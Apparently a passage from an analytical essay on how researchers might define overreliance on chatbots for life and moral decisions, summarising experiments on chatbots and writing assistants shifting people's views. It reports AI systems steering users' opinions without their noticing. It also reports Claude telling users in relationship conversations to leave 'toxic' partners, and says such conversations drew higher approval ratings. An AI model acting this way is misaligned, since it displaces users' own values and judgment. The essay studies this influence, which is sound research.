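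The rival standards are easier to compare using a single case. An archivist has a secure but dull job and enough savings to live on for a year. She asks a chatbot whether to resign and train as a furniture restorer. It tells her to resign, and everything it says about courses, pay and notice periods is true. She hands in her notice that afternoon.

| Standard | When it counts as overreliance | What researchers would need to know |
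|---|---|---|
| **Later regret or wellbeing** | She regrets resigning, or is worse off than if she had stayed | How she feels months or years later, and how similar people who stayed feel |
| **Fit with her own values** | Resigning conflicts with what she cared about before she asked | Her values before the conversation |
| **Reasons of her own** | She can't explain the decision except by citing the chatbot | Her explanation, and where its parts came from |
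| **Variety across users** | The chatbot makes many people's decisions more alike | What many people decide with and without the chatbot |

### When people endorse what they were led to choose

By the standard of regret, the archivist overrelied if her workshop fails and she wishes she had kept her job. The verdict depends partly on luck, as it does under the outcome-based definition, because one rich customer might have saved the workshop.

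A harder problem is that the choice may change the person who later judges it. After a year among furniture restorers, she may care less about her pension and be glad she resigned. If the chatbot had told her to stay, she might have become head of the archive and been glad she stayed. She would pass the test whichever advice the chatbot had given.

Experiments on moral judgment suggest that chatbots can produce lasting changes of this kind. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone and, a week later, judge each one again after discussing it with a chatbot. Half of the chatbots, assigned at random, argued from deontological principles, which forbid certain acts whatever their results, and half from utilitarian ones, which favour the best overall result. The researchers estimated each person's deontological and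 utilitarian inclinations from their pattern of answers.

People moved towards the principles of the chatbot they talked to. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. When they judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. If both groups endorse their new judgments, we can't use that endorsement to show that either group relied on its chatbot appropriately.

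Participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, although Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this. Their second experiment, with 274 people, also covered questions that the chatbots had not discussed. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination compared with a group that had no chatbot. A stronger deontological inclination was correlated with less willingness to support new policies such as mandatory vaccination. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect on views about policy.

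Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of misdeeds on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. A chatbot then tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings it had tried to lower had fallen from an average of 7.5 to 6.8. Among the 26 who had also given low ratings, the ratings it had tried to raise had risen from an average of 3.2 to 4.7.

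People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the second time, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that avoided moral topics, and the researchers conclude that people were unaware of the influence. The equal ratings are indirect evidence of this. People who don't notice an influence are unlikely to regret it.

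Researchers could avoid some of these problems by randomly giving undecided employees a chatbot that favours resigning or one that favours staying, and comparing their wellbeing a year later. This would show which advice works out better on average, but not whether the archivist relied too heavily on the advice, because each group would include both people who thought hard about it and people who followed it at once.

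### What she valued before she asked

Using the archivist's earlier values avoids the problem of later endorsement, because the chatbot had not yet influenced them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how researchers could measure such values. The study's 121 participants completed a 21-item questionnaire about what mattered to them, then considered eight everyday dilemmas in which two values conflicted. For example, a dilemma about leaving a stable job for an art residency set self-direction against security. The researchers treated the option linked to whichever of the two values a participant had scored higher as the one the participant's values favoured.

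Participants saw replies from three AI advisors and chose which one they would prefer to ask. Suppose a woman who puts family first is deciding whether to accept a promotion. The first advisor tells her to decline because her children need her time. The second also tells her to decline, but so that she will be free for a bigger offer later. The third tells her to accept because the extra money will help her care for her children.

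Participants chose the third kind of advisor, which shared their reasons but not the decision their values supposedly favoured, in 40% of cases, and each of the others in about 30%. An even split would have been 33%, so the preference was modest. The study measured which advisor people would ask, not whether they would follow its advice.

Judging reliance by prior values is difficult in this design because the same value can support either choice. An archivist who cares most about security might stay for the salary, or leave because she expects the archive to lose its funding. Park and colleagues caution that one value can motivate different actions. A questionnaire score therefore can't establish that resigning went against her values.

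Values can also change for good reasons. While talking to the chatbot, the archivist might realise that she had valued security mainly because her parents did. If a friend had helped her realise this, we would not usually say that she had relied on the friend too much. But if we judged her by her old values, we would count the change as a failure.

The archivist's own views about delegation may be a better guide. When Park and colleagues asked participants to consider new tasks, they chose to go without an advisor 12% of the time if they would only consult it, but 38% of the time if it would act on their behalf. Many people evidently have limits on what they will hand over, and researchers could ask about those limits in advance. If the archivist had said she would never let a chatbot decide about her job, and then let one do so, she would have relied on it more than she herself thought right.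 This test works only for people who have such a limit, and a chatbot could also lead them to relax it.

### Regret and lost values in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of regret and of conflict with users' values in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The paper lists two of its four authors, Sharma and McCain, as working at Anthropic.

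They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. In their example, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time has an AI draft her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misrepresents her position, her action conflicts with her values even though she understands the facts and knows what she cares about.

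Transcripts seldom reveal a user's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate that potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of users handing over value judgments or personal decisions were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

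In some of the relationship conversations, users repeatedly asked what to do, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or told them to leave. If the man who asks whether to leave his partner had a conversation like this, the rating would identify a risk, but it wouldn't show whether leaving was right for him.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. They found users adopting or acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that conflicted with users' values in 0.018%, about one in 5,600. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Those who had adopted distorted beliefs mostly went on believing them, so looking only for regret would miss much of the harm.

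Approval ratings would be an even worse guide. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values.

The rates are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, and the difference between them determines whether a conversation is included in the 8%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the figures for actual disempowerment are also probably too low, because they studied each conversation in isolation. If an archivist regrets her resignation a year later, she is unlikely to mention it in the same conversation.

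### Reasons that came from the chatbot

Asking the archivist why she resigned may not show whether the decision was her own, though it seems a more direct test. If she cites her boredom, her savings and her love of old chairs, the decision will look like hers, but she may have got those reasons from the chatbot. Experiments with writing assistants show how easily that can happen.

In the first large experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Posts written with an assistant were about twice as likely to take its side as posts written without one.

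The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The positive assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the negative one by 0.19. These effects are small, but the task took about six minutes.

Laziness explains only part of the result. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistants influenced the posts of even those who spent four to six minutes writing. Only 10% of people whose assistant agreed with them, and 30% of those whose assistant disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. The researchers had deliberately made the assistants strongly one-sided, so ordinary ones may have less effect.

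A later study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

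That comparison suggests that taking part in the writing matters. Jakesch and colleagues had already proposed that people without firm views may infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people working with an opinionated assistant evaluate and develop the ideas it presents instead of searching their memories for ideas. Someone who has written a post this way can give reasons for her opinion, and many of the words will be hers, but she may never have looked for reasons against it.

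Experiments show that people may also follow moral advice that comes without reasons. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people the dilemma of whether to push the stranger off the bridge. Each person first read advice for or against pushing him, given with or without an argument and attributed to either ChatGPT or a human "moral advisor". The table shows the share of people who then judged that pushing him was right.

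| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, with an argument** | 70% | 27% |
| **ChatGPT, without an argument** | 77% | 23% |
| **Moral advisor, with an argument** | 75% | 18% |
| **Moral advisor, without an argument** | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find dilemmas uncomfortable, that any advice offers a way out, and that people may find reasons for their judgment afterwards. If so, the student's ability to defend her answer is weak evidence of how she reached it.

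People are also poor judges of whether advice has influenced them. In an earlier experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked 767 people whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. But the judgments participants thought they would have made on their own still varied with the advice they had read.

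A better test would have the archivist list her reasons for and against resigning before she opens the chat. Researchers could then see which reasons the chatbot had added and whether she had weighed her original ones. But making the list might make her less dependent on the chatbot, so it would work better as a remedy than as a measure of how people normally behave. The standard can also be too strict, because someone who dreads every Monday may be right to leave her job even if she can't explain what is wrong with it.

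### When many people get the same advice

One person's resignation can't show whether a chatbot makes people's decisions more alike. Researchers would have to compare large groups of people who use one with large groups who don't, and they have done this mainly for writing. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who wrote with a language model produced less diverse ideas and more similar phrasing, even after they stopped using it.

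How an assistant affects the variety of people's writing depends on the model. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text, describes research by Padmakumar and He in which essays became more similar or less similar depending on how varied the assistant's suggestions were. It also describes an experiment in which an assistant shifted Indian authors' writing towards Western norms, so that they described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. Each author might be satisfied with their description, but variety is lost when thousands of people write the same one.

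Loss of variety can be a misleading measure of a chatbot's influence on decisions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unhappy employees would resign without consulting a chatbot, but 500 resign after consulting one. The chatbot has changed 400 decisions, yet the group is more varied than before because it is now evenly split. Researchers would have to measure the direction of the change to detect this influence. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) does this for posts on contested topics when a language model drafts or polishes them, and notes that LinkedIn already offers a tool for improving posts.

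People's decisions can also become more alike because they have all learned something useful, such as how to recognise a fraudulent job offer. Even when the loss of variety is harmful, that doesn't mean any one person relied on the chatbot too much. The archivist may have had good reasons to resign, whatever the other 999 employees did. This standard therefore works better for judging a chatbot's effect on society than for judging its users.

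### Influence, dependence or overreliance

Every standard has serious gaps, so one could stop using the word "overreliance" for such cases. Jakesch and colleagues call the effect of their writing assistants "latent persuasion". If the archivist starts asking a chatbot about every decision, the separate term "overdependence" describes the pattern. Sharma and colleagues also argue that deference is not a problem in itself, since children reasonably defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them.

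The best reason for this restraint is that "overreliance" implies a limit on how much reliance is appropriate, and where there is no right answer, critics may set that limit by their own tastes. Someone who says that the archivist overrelied on AI may mean only that they would have done the task themselves.

However, people can give a recommendation more weight than it deserves even if nobody knows the right decision. The bridge experiment shows how researchers could detect this. When ChatGPT gave no argument, 77% of people approved of pushing the stranger if it advised them to, and 23% approved if it advised them not to. Assuming nobody did the opposite of the advice, about 23% would have approved whatever ChatGPT said, another 23% would have disapproved whatever it said, and the remaining 54% would have judged as it advised. Since ChatGPT gave them no argument, deference is a more natural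 explanation than persuasion.

We can judge how much weight the advice deserved without knowing whether pushing the stranger is right. A verdict given without an argument deserves little weight if it could easily have gone the other way. In December 2022, ChatGPT gave Krügel and colleagues opposite answers to essentially the same question about sacrificing one life to save five. It later stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, but language models can still give inconsistent moral verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that their verdicts were fairly stable under superficial changes of wording but often changed with the point of view from which the story was told. Changes in how the researchers asked for the verdict had the largest effect.

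Following weak advice is not always a mistake. A person who is evenly torn between two options loses little by letting a chatbot decide. The participants in the bridge experiment also had nothing at stake. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't correctly recall the advice and its source, which may have made the advice look more influential than it was.

The human advisor had about as much influence, so this kind of deference is not specific to AI. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, likewise found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions much as expert advice did, though it did not affect every kind of decision. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced by both sources, and this was unrelated to their trust in AI.

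"Overreliance" is therefore a fair description of the archivist's decision if she would have stayed if the chatbot had told her to, and its answer gave her little reason to choose either way. She had a year's savings at stake, and the chatbot had no information about her beyond what she had typed. If the conversation helped her see why she wanted to leave, and she would have resisted advice to stay, then the chatbot influenced her, but she didn't rely on it too much. Researchers can't observe what she would have decided given the opposite advice, but they can randomise the advice across many people. She can try something similar before she hands in her notice, by asking the chatbot to make the case for staying and seeing whether she changes her mind.
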